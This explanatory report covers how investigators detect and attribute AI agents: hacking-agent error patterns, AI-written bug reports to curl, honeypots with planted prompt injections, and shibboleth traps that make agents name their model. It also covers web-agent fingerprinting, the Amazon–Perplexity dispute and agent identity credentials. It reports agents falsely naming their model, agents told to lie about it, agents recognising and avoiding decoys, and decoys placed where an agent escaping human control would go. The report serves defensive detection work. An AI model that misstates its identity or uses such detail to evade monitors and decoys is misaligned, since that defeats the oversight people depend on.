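*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) records such mistakes by an agent attacking a deliberately vulnerable practice computer in an isolated laboratory. The agent ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for ordinary hardware. Over three runs it completed six of the 55 tasks it attempted, succeeding against the same two services each time. For both services, the scan of the target had pointed to a single obvious action.

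The agent repeatedly made up commands and options, used tools on services they weren't made for, and misread error messages as signs of progress. When told that an approach had failed, it often retried the same command with slightly different wording.

That last habit might help an investigator most. A simple script that retries will normally send the same command, and a script with a list of alternatives will move on to the next one. A person may rephrase a failed command once or twice, but would probably soon notice that it was still the same command. A long series of rewordings that all fail for the same reason would therefore point towards a weak language model, although a confused beginner with an AI assistant could produce one too.

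You and colleagues found these patterns easy to detect, but they had the agent's own logs. Their controller, the part of the harness that checked each command, blocked many bad commands before they reached the target, so a victim would have seen fewer mistakes than the model made. The experiment also involved only one model and one target, and You and colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of current small models.

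A better model would leave different traces. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also failed most of the time, but they kept finding new approaches. Repeated dead ends and quick changes of plan can both come from AI agents, so someone who looked for only one of these patterns would miss many agents. Abrupt changes of subject are another possible sign. Stenberg notes in his slides that AI-written answers to his follow-up questions easily drifted off topic.

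### How long the marks lasted at curl

The reports to curl are a rare case in which the same marks can be followed for more than a year. Stenberg's slides list the signs he recognised by February 2026, including perfect English, excessive politeness, many bullet points and great length from the first message. One report contained stronger evidence, because the curl team could check its claims against the program, unlike an impression of politeness. It described a function that didn't exist, a crash that didn't happen and a debugger session that nobody had run.

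Even so, Stenberg couldn't count the AI-written reports precisely. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he estimated that about 20% of the reports that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text. He said bad reports apparently written by people were increasing too, and he suspected AI was behind many of them. In his slides from February 2026, he put the share of slop between 30% and 70%.

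| Period | Reports with a real security flaw | Fabricated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | About one in six | Rare |
| First half of 2025 | About 5% | About 20% of all reports |
| April 2026 | 15–16% | No longer a problem |
| November 2026, one batch of 45 | 11% | One report completely wrong |

The first figure comes from the news site LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg. The April assessment appears in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

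Fabricated findings therefore went from a common sign of AI to a rare one within months, while AI use kept increasing. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. An analyst who had learned in 2025 to recognise AI by its fabricated findings would have taken most of these reports for human work.

Better tools and the end of curl's rewards for reports are both plausible explanations for the change. Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying rewards, which ranged from $500 to $10,000, at the end of January 2026. That may have driven away people who submitted whatever a chatbot gave them. Fabrications have persisted elsewhere. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*,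 Google paused its own reward scheme for open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, most of which were invalid. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite curl as evidence that invented findings are rapidly disappearing. They may be right about the best models, but curl is a single project that changed its incentives just before the improvement.

The remaining mistakes are subtler. AI models reporting flaws in curl now mostly exaggerate real problems instead of inventing them. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team accepted one, judged another to be an ordinary bug, and found that the other three described documented behaviour. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent 45 more reports. The team confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last had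 the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Exaggeration is a much weaker sign of AI than invention, because people who hope for money or recognition exaggerate too.

Excessive length has lasted longer than invented flaws as a sign of AI-written reports. Stenberg complained about it in February 2026 and again in November, when he wrote that AI reports were excessively long however simple the issue. This may be because an invented flaw makes a report worthless, so both developers and users want to eliminate such flaws, while a long report can still succeed. But length would be easy to change. Horikawa and colleagues warn that a new default style for commit messages could make existing detectors obsolete.

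Length also doesn't indicate who decided to send a report, since both the reports people pasted from a chatbot and the 45 from Anthropic's automated service were too long.

### Identifying the model and the operator's language

Style is most useful when investigators already know that an AI was involved and want to know which one. They can compare the text or code with samples from known models. Ghaleb's results suggest that this can work well for agents that appear in the samples, and *AgenTag* needed only ten labelled pull requests to add a new agent to its list. It also gave some warning when an agent wasn't on the list (AUC 0.84). A comparison can also give evidence that a particular model wasn't the source, as it did for the agents on Alibaba's map service that called themselves Claude.

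A match in style may come from the harness instead of the model. Copilot's template made its commits easy to recognise whatever the code contained, and both Copilot and Cursor let users choose between models from several companies. In the attacks on online shops that Fagerland found, DeepSeek's model may have been running inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Messages in such a case could follow Claude Code's conventions even though another company's model wrote them. Investigators would need samples from the same model in different harnesses to distinguish the model's style from the harness's.

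Text around the model's output sometimes reveals more about the operator. People tend to write instructions in a language they know well, and models usually answer in the language of the instructions, so comments, file names and log messages may be in that language too. The person behind the attacks on the shops gave instructions in Chinese, and Google found Russian-language comments in a case it reported in November 2026. A language narrows the search only a little, because people in many countries may share it and a model can write in dozens of others on request. Instructions the operator typed are better evidence than comments the model generated, but they are usually on the operator's machines or in the provider's records, where the victim can't see them.

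## Decoys and tests that make an agent reveal itself

A defender who controls a system can set it up so that an AI agent, a script and a person are likely to respond differently. Most attempts use a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users that exists to attract and record intruders. The method is much older than AI agents. In 1986 Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A decoy can also be as small as a fake password that sets off an alarm when someone tries it.

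### Why a decoy helps with rare events

Nobody has a good reason to visit a decoy, so it records few harmless events, which eases the base-rate problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect almost no false positives.

Suppose the owner of Axelsson's imagined computer system, which has two intrusions a day, adds a decoy file. Half of the intruders open it, and an employee opens it by mistake once a month. Over 30 days, the decoy raises 30 correct alarms and one false one, and misses the other 30 intrusions. About 97% of its alarms are correct, compared with two thirds for the better of Axelsson's detectors. Half may be a low estimate for an attractive decoy, since Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional testers exploring a network interacted with its decoys. Backup and antivirus programs may also open every file on a system, so the owner would have to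 exclude them from triggering the alarm.

An alarm from a decoy is evidence of an intruder, but the intruder may not be an AI. AI agents can still be extremely rare among visitors to a decoy on the open internet, though they are less rare among visitors to one deep inside a company's network. A decoy inside the network can also help to show whether an agent had permission. If none of the company's own agents needs a certain file, an agent that opens it has gone beyond its task. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that AI developers plant files that look like model weights, in case an agent tries to copy itself out.

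Decoys can also protect a system that has real users. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), Roh, Ryu and colleagues had an AI model read the code of web applications and plan fake pages and credentials for them. A router moved any visitor who used one to an isolated copy of the application. An attack program called ARTEX compromised the real application in 20 of 40 tasks without the decoys and in none of 31 valid runs with them. However, the router would also move a person or a script that used a fake credential, so it detects attackers without showing whether they are AI agents.

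### Planted instructions in the Palisade honeypot

In October 2024, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, began using a honeypot to look for AI agents. Reworr and Volkov set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses in several countries. The servers seemed to offer poorly protected remote login. Reworr and Volkov gave them sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them in search engines that hackers use to find targets.

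They hid instructions for AI models in the servers' welcome messages, files and replies to common commands. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model may follow instructions in any text it reads. One instruction described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A script would ignore it because scripts don't interpret language. A person could answer it but would need several seconds to read the text and type.

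A visitor that followed an instruction counted as a "potential" AI agent. One that also replied about as fast as the researchers' own test agents, within roughly 1.7 seconds, counted as "confirmed". The timing check only ruled out people, since most ordinary bots were just as fast.

The project's latest published count, from early 2026, is more than 21 million connection attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The Reworr and Volkov dashboard showed the same numbers of potential and confirmed agents in December 2025, after 16.6 million attempts, so more than four million further attempts produced no new detections.

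The 14 potential agents may not be 14 separate agents. The dashboard lists 14 attempts from seven internet addresses, three of which account for ten of the attempts. None of the ten passed the timing check. A curious person who noticed the strange instruction and tried it a few times could have produced them. Reworr and Volkov think one early session, with gaps of more than ten seconds between commands, was probably a person. A recent model that reasons before acting can easily take ten seconds too, so a session like that would be harder to interpret today.

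Even if all 14 were mistakes, the planted instructions would have a false positive rate of one in 1.5 million. That is more than 100 times lower than the 0.009% rate at which half the alarms in the earlier worked example would be correct. This low rate doesn't settle whether the visitors were AI agents, because agents that follow the instructions seem to be about as rare on these servers.

The count probably also misses some agents, since it treats any agent that ignored the instructions as an ordinary bot. Reworr writes in *Hunting for AI Hackers* that the team had not yet measured how often the method was wrong. The team had tested it on agents running GPT-4o, and developers have since trained models to resist such instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a similar instruction that asked agents running five recent models to name their model. In 30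 attacks, no agent gave its own model's name. In nine of them, the agent had found the word "trap" in the name of the laboratory's computer, so the researchers could judge the agents' reactions only in the other 21. In all 21, the agent recognised the instruction as a prompt injection, and in 12 it also called the server a trap.

### How a shibboleth trap works

Pasquini and colleagues therefore replaced the planted instruction with a task that an intruder must complete to get what it wants. Completing the task provides evidence about the software behind the intruder. The name comes from a Bible story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced "shibboleth".

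One of the decoys imitates a server that holds passwords and keys for electricity substations. A visit goes as follows:

1. The visitor tries to connect. The server refuses unless the visitor names the AI model it is using, in a set format.
2. If the visitor gives a placeholder or the name of a retired model, the server returns an error and the visitor can try again.
3. The visitor requests the passwords. The server first requires several short texts, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change. Each text has to be at least 80 characters long, and the visitor can't submit the same one twice.
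4. The server releases fake passwords, and the researchers analyse the names and texts.

The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a real standard for connecting AI models to tools, so its request for a model name looks routine. In a comparison with the planted instruction, requiring the name produced a correct answer in 14 of 15 attacks.

Pasquini and colleagues look for requirements that different AI systems will meet in different ways. They measure the difference between two systems by the total variation distance (TV), where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each system gives a certain answer:

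TV = ½ × the sum of |P₁ − P₂| over all possible answers

If two models both try the username "admin" 80% of the time and otherwise use different names, the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If their answers never overlap, the distance is 1. A paragraph of free text leaves much more room for differences than a username.

Agents often gave more than one model name. They gave at least one false name in 32% of the runs, and only 49% of all the names they sent were correct. A simple rule still identified the right model in 89% of the runs, while always taking the first name would have been right in 76%. The rule takes the first name that has the right format, refers to an AI model, and isn't on a list of placeholders and retired models. When one agent running Claude Sonnet 5 sent the names of six older models before its own, the rule correctly picked the seventh name.

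Of the 15 models in the study, 13 at some point falsely gave their name to the substation server as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Claude model. An agent may be more honest in conversation than when it is trying to get past a login, but its claim to be Claude is weak evidence in both cases. This supports Swarmchasers' caution about the agents on Alibaba's map service that called themselves Claude.

If there is no acceptable name, the system compares the visitor's texts with samples from known models. It splits each text into fragments of two to five characters and gives more weight to fragments that are rare across the whole collection. The average over a visitor's texts is a long list of numbers called a fingerprint, *f*. Each known model *m* has an average fingerprint *T*ₘ from earlier test attacks. The classifier chooses the model with the highest value of

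cos(*f* − *μ*, *T*ₘ − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average fingerprint of the sample attacks, and subtracting it removes what the models have in common. The cosine is 1 if the visitor and the known model differ from that average in the same direction, and 0 if their differences are unrelated.

### Accuracy across 15 models

The researchers had agents attack the decoys. The agents ran on 15 different models and carried out seven kinds of task, such as collecting passwords or looking for weaknesses. The table shows how often each method identified the right model. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

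| Decoy | Declared names only | Texts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change-approval desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote-login server | 84% | None collected | – |

Most of this accuracy comes from agents stating which model they are. The texts add two or three percentage points, mainly for models that name themselves less often. The combined method still reached 90% to 92% accuracy when the classifier had no samples from the harness or the kind of task being tested.

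Accuracy could be lower for models outside the group of 15, because Pasquini and colleagues refined the decoys through repeated simulated attacks using models from that group. Many of the most capable proprietary models refused the attack tasks, so the group includes few of them.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents running six of the models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of the runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of the classifier that used only the texts fell much less, from 81% to 77%. This suggests that a model's writing can identify it even when it gives a false name, though the experiment didn't test other kinds of disguise.

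The 77% is probably too high an estimate for a real attack. In the main evaluation, the text classifier averaged only 53% on the same six models. The concealment experiment used a single task, and the classifier had already seen samples of that task from every model, which may explain much of the difference.

The researchers also propose ignoring the model name an agent declares unless they have writing samples from that model. This change raised overall accuracy on agents that lied from 8% to 79%. But none of the false names in the experiment belonged to a model with samples, so the new rule could reject all of them.

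### Identifying the harness

The texts contain little evidence of the harness, so Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy that tests how a harness handles routine events. It imitates a system for updating remote computers, and its log contains three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a credential before passing it to the model, and they do this in different ways. Which credential the visitor later tries, and whether it is complete, therefore helps narrow down which harness the visitor uses.

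The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Harnesses have different time limits for slow commands, so the researchers record when the visitor gives up or moves on. They also check whether requests that a model probably issued together arrive at the same time or one after another.

These tests identified the right harness in 92% of the runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of the runs, the identification was based on clear evidence and was always right. Another 47% relied on weaker signs that the model could also have produced, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5 in this experiment, so some of its apparent traits might come from the model.

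Half of the six errors were in sessions with only four to six requests, so longer visits might reduce errors. *Honeyval* (2026) compared decoy websites that used a language model to reply with one that followed fixed rules. Most attacking agents interacted significantly longer with the language-model decoys. Some agents recognise decoys and leave, as skilled human intruders do, so honeypot counts are probably too low.

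### Fingerprints of web agents

Ordinary websites can run similar tests on AI agents that browse the web. *Whose Agent Are You?*, the study that reported 100% accuracy on a specially built site, used pages that agents were likely to handle differently. One button appeared only when the visitor moved the mouse over a panel, and only two of the six agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. Another agent, Skyvern, filled in text boxes without pressing any keys.

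The study also included 30 people and 90 visits by three conventional crawlers (scripts that follow links and collect pages), so it tested whether a visitor was an AI agent as well as which agent it was. The best possible F1 score is 1.

| Evidence | Accuracy for all visitors | F1 score for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | 0.54 |
| Encrypted connection | 77% | 0.97 |
| Browser headers | 82% | 0.95 |
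| Behaviour on the page (without crawlers) | 100% | 1.00 |

Timing was worse at identifying people than at identifying any of the agents or crawlers. The connection and headers appeared to identify people much better, but all 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the device or network, the F1 score for people fell to 0.84 for the connection and 0.94 for the headers.

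The experiment's design may also partly explain the perfect score for behaviour. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, while the people had instructions to complete every page. The classifier's inputs included the pages each visitor opened. An agent that skips the last page would be much harder to notice on a website where visitors choose which pages to open.

Thirty people are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of people, it would still make no errors on a sample of 30 about one time in five. On a website where one visitor in 10,000 was an AI agent and the rest were people, that rate would produce around 500 false alarms for every agent caught.

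Three of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and still behaved differently. So this kind of evidence seems to identify an agent's harness, or the product as a whole, more than its model. But Pasquini and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lugoloobi and colleagues that used a browsing agent's actions and timing to distinguish 14 underlying models. They also describe Trace, which identified the model family of attacking agents from the commands they ran on a honeypot. It was correct in 98% of sessions, but with only seven candidate models and one attack scenario.

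### People, scripts and unknown models

The shibboleth study doesn't show that a visitor is an AI, because Pasquini and colleagues assume that an AI agent is attacking and didn't include people or scripts among the candidates. The text classifier always returns the most similar model in its collection, so it would name a model even if a person had written the log entry and the other texts by hand. The accuracy of about 90% therefore applies only when an investigator already knows that an AI was involved.

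The decoys might still provide good evidence of an AI if someone tested them for that purpose. Few scripts could write a suitable note about a substation and replace it when the server rejected it. A person could, but would usually take longer. In one recorded run with Kimi K3, the server rejected a note of about 60 words, and a new note of similar length arrived nine seconds later. A person typing 40 words a minute would need about a minute and a half to type a note that long. Someone pasting text from an AI assistant could come much closer to the agent's time.

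To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would have to send ordinary attack tools, people, and people with AI assistants to the same decoys, then count how many of each completed the writing and how quickly. Without those figures, passing the test is some evidence that a visitor is an AI agent, but the strength of that evidence is unknown.

The text classifier will always misidentify a model that isn't in its collection. If half of the visits to the change-approval desk came from such models, its accuracy would fall from 54% to 27%. Researchers can add a model using a few sample attacks and no retraining, but only if they can run the model themselves, which rules out any that a company keeps private.

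A declared name can help because an agent may name a model that the researchers have never tested. Pasquini and colleagues put some of their decoys on the internet on a small scale and recorded real attack attempts. One decoy identified DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in their experiments. The identification is plausible, but outside the laboratory there is no known answer to check it against, and false names were common even in the laboratory.

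### What a model's name leaves open

Identifying the model behind an agent does not identify its operator, and even the model provider's records may lead only to another victim. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, which describes honeypots that imitate AI systems, reports that attackers took over other organisations' exposed AI services and used them to run agents against third parties without the owners' knowledge.

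Investigators also cannot tell what an agent was trying to do from the name of its model. At the change-approval desk, the text classifier did equally well on kinds of task it had never seen, which suggests that the texts depend more on the model than on the agent's goal. Investigators would learn more about that goal from what the visitor looked for and took.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near things that an agent would need to keep running outside human control, such as computing clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. But an agent working for a thief would go after the same things, and the researchers describe telling the two kinds of agent apart as an unsolved problem. They suggest that pauses at decision points might show that a person is reviewing the agent's work, although a slow model could pause at the same points.

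## Commerce, where automation is normal

Trading firms, online shops and cryptocurrency speculators already run software that reacts in fractions of a second, never stops and works in thousands of places at once. Such activity needs explaining on a company's internal network, but much of the business in a market is done this way. Evidence that software placed an order or changed a price is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. An investigator has to ask whose software it was and who had agreed to its use.

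### How much buying and selling is automated

In January 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made up half or more of all US share trading. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2015) found a program on at least one side of almost 80% of trading in currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell currency later at a price fixed now. Both figures are old, but there is little reason to think that either has fallen.

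If programs place 80% of the orders in a market, a positive result from even a perfect test for automation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8) in favor of an AI agent.

Shops use pricing software in the same way. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller repeatedly set its price to 1.270589 times the other's, and the other then reset its own to 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27% (1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268), and ten rounds multiplied them by nearly 11. The higher price peaked at more than $23 million. Eisen could work out the rule from the prices alone, and a fixed ratio to six decimal places is strong evidence of a script, but the sellers' only fault was leaving their software unattended.

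Most pricing software is harder to spot. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which don't announce when they start using such software. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. Stations that showed such changes had probably adopted the software, and their profit margins rose if they had competitors nearby. So behaviour can reveal automation even when nobody declares it. A regulator might well worry about the higher margins, but using the software was legal.

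On public blockchains, which are shared records of cryptocurrency transactions, bots make most of the large transfers. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2020) describe bots that watch for pending trades and outbid each other to have their own processed first. Transfers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, totaled about $2.2 trillion in April 2024, according to a measure that Visa developed with the data company Allium. Excluding transfers that looked like the work of bots or very large traders left $149 billion, or about 7%.

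Purchases by AI agents are newer and much harder to count. Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents to shops, estimated that AI and agents "influenced" $14.2 billion of the about $79 billion spent online worldwide on Black Friday 2025. That includes purchases people made themselves after an AI recommended something, so the amount spent by agents acting alone must be lower, perhaps far lower.

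### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, a fall too large to miss. At 2:45 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading for five seconds in the E-Mini, a future based on the S&P 500 share index, and prices began to rise again.

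Explaining the crash took much longer, although everyone knew that programs had placed most of the orders. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* nearly five months later. They gave this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market that was already nervous. Its program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
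2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then started selling them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
3. The firm's program treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares.

The firm was hedging its investments, which is ordinary. CME objected the next day that the firm's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling, and only 1.3% of the day's total. According to the joint report itself, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts when prices hit their low, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so during the recovery.

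In April 2015, British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, at the request of US prosecutors. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. They said that on the day of the crash, his program changed or replaced its sell orders more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC alleged that this contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

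His guilty plea didn't settle what caused the crash. By the CFTC's own account, his program had stopped at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) concludes that his orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash and largely supports the 2010 explanation. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, so they are unlikely to have triggered the crash, though that pattern may have made it worse.

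All these researchers had much better evidence than a website owner usually has. Exchange records tied each futures order to an account, and no one doubted that software was involved. But the records couldn't directly show whether Sarao meant to let his orders trade, or how prices would have moved without them.

Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a program for Sarao. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and the government dropped them. So it was unclear how far the program's maker was responsible, even though Sarao had confessed and the program was known.

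### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A similar question about an AI shopping agent is now before the courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an assistant that can access a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself), which would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

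In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents openly. Amazon sued a few days later, and its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, accuses the agent of posing as a human customer. Amazon also said it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents because they don't look at advertising.

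The way the assistant works helps explain Amazon's difficulty. It sends screenshots of the customer's page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The customer's computer then carries out that step on Amazon's site. Amazon would therefore see a real customer's computer, connection and login, with a browser label that millions of people share.

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in northern California, barred Perplexity from sending its AI agents into Amazon customers' accounts while Amazon's lawsuit continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The customers had given the agents permission, but Amazon had refused it, and she thought the customers' permission was not enough. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots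 Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold eight days later.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that this means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". On that view, the customer had used a tool to access Amazon's computers, and Perplexity had not accessed them. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

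The decision depends heavily on the route the messages take. In an older case, Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company whose own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform. Perplexity's instructions, by contrast, pass through the customer's computer first. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website.

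The court was interpreting a law about breaking into computers, so an identical purchase could be legal or illegal depending on which computer relays it. That seems odd, but the ruling left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers. If they are the ones who access the site, Amazon might be able to bring claims against them instead.

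On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

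Amazon also began blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms of use. So Amazon must have recognised Muse at least some of the time without Muse identifying itself, perhaps from the kinds of browser and behavioural traits that researchers use to tell web agents apart.

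On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final ruling on whether Perplexity acted unlawfully.

The facts of the case are unusually clear for an investigator. Both companies agree on which AI agent made the purchases, and the customers had asked for them. But it is unsettled whether the agent had permission. The customers allowed it, Amazon did not, and the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal without ruling on whose decision counts.

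### From behaviour to identity

A purchase that nobody approved can look exactly like an approved one, so banks, websites and payment companies try to establish who is responsible for an account or agent. Each type of check provides useful information, but a real person or company can pass it and then leave every decision to software.

**Customer checks.** A US bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. For a company, it generally also has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% and one person with significant control. These checks show that a real person was behind the account when it opened, but not who decides on its payments a year later. A customer may legitimately leave those decisions to a program.

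**Ownership records.** Some governments keep registers of who owns and controls companies. The UK's covers people with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and in November 2025 it began to require directors and controlling owners to prove their identity. The United States narrowed its new federal register in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies created in the country. An accurate entry shows who has the legal right to direct a company, but even a genuine director may not know what the company's software has bought.

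**Signed agent credentials.** A user-agent string is weak evidence because any program can send any text. A digital signature is much harder to fake. In Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the process works roughly like this:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends to a website.
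3. The website checks the signature against the published key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request. Checking for one would probably have immediately exposed the criminals who used a popular agent's name at the online marketplace. It wouldn't have helped the telecom carrier, where a real agent appeared as an ordinary browser, unless the carrier had rejected all unsigned traffic, which would have blocked nearly all its customers.

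Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or reward the use of agent identifiers in critical infrastructure, and to agree on common standards before companies' incompatible systems become established. They also call for research into better runtime attestation, which proves what software is running. A signature alone would stay valid if someone replaced the model or changed its instructions. Attestation could reveal that the program had changed, but not whether anyone still supervised it.

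Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, both announced in 2025, let a shop check that a payment comes from an agent the network recognises. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, also records what the customer agreed to. The customer signs the contents of the basket if she is present for the purchase. Otherwise, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as the product and a maximum price.

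Of all these methods, a signed mandate comes closest to showing whether anyone authorised a purchase. If a mandate allows running shoes for up to $120, it is evidence that the agent had permission to spend $110 on running shoes, but not $300 on a watch. But a very broad mandate ("buy stock that will sell at a profit") gives little evidence about any particular purchase, and the person who signs it could be acting for someone else who makes the real decisions.

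**Tracing through the model provider.** Chocron and colleagues propose a method that, unlike those above, doesn't need the operator's cooperation. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary into something the agent will read, such as an unusual reference code in a customer service message. If the agent passes the message to a hosted model, the code appears in the provider's logs. The authorised body then gives the provider the code and a narrow time window, and the provider searches for the session and the customer account.

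An exact code is enough if the operator isn't trying to avoid tracing, and Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection in that setting. For hostile operators, they use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, page type and layout. These are less distinctive than a code, so the time window matters more. Suppose a canary has five independent features, each of which appears by chance in one session in ten. All five will appear together in one session in 100,000. A search of a million sessions would produce about ten false matches on average, and a search of 10,000 would produce 0.1.

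The search leads to an account but not necessarily to the person in charge, because the account may belong to a company that resells access to the model or to someone whose login was stolen. The method also can't trace agents that run entirely on the operator's own hardware. Because the provider has to search its customers' conversations, Chocron and colleagues propose limiting requests to authorised bodies and recording each one.

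| Method | What it certifies | What it leaves open if someone fronts for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | A real person or company opened the account | Who or what decides on transactions |
| Ownership record | Who has the legal right to control the company | Whether they use that right |
| Signed credential | The holder of a certain key signed the request | Who instructs the agent, and whether anyone supervises it |
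| Payment mandate | Someone with the customer's key agreed to certain terms | Whether that person made the decision |
| Tracing by canary | Which provider account ran the model | Who controls the account |

### One resale business, run in three ways

In an invented example, Dana buys unopened clearance goods in the United States and resells them on an online marketplace. These records would show 160 sales a month at an average of $25, which brings in $4,000. They would also show that she spends $2,600 on stock, $600 on marketplace fees and $500 on postage, leaving $300.

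The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law, requires marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and tax number of any seller with at least 200 sales of new or unused goods and $5,000 in revenue over 12 months. Dana has 1,920 sales and $48,000 in revenue, so the marketplace knows who she is.

In the first version, Dana does everything by hand. In the second, an AI agent chooses the stock, sets the prices and answers customers. Dana has declared it to the marketplace, and she reads its weekly report. Renting a server and access to a model costs $60 a month, which leaves $240.

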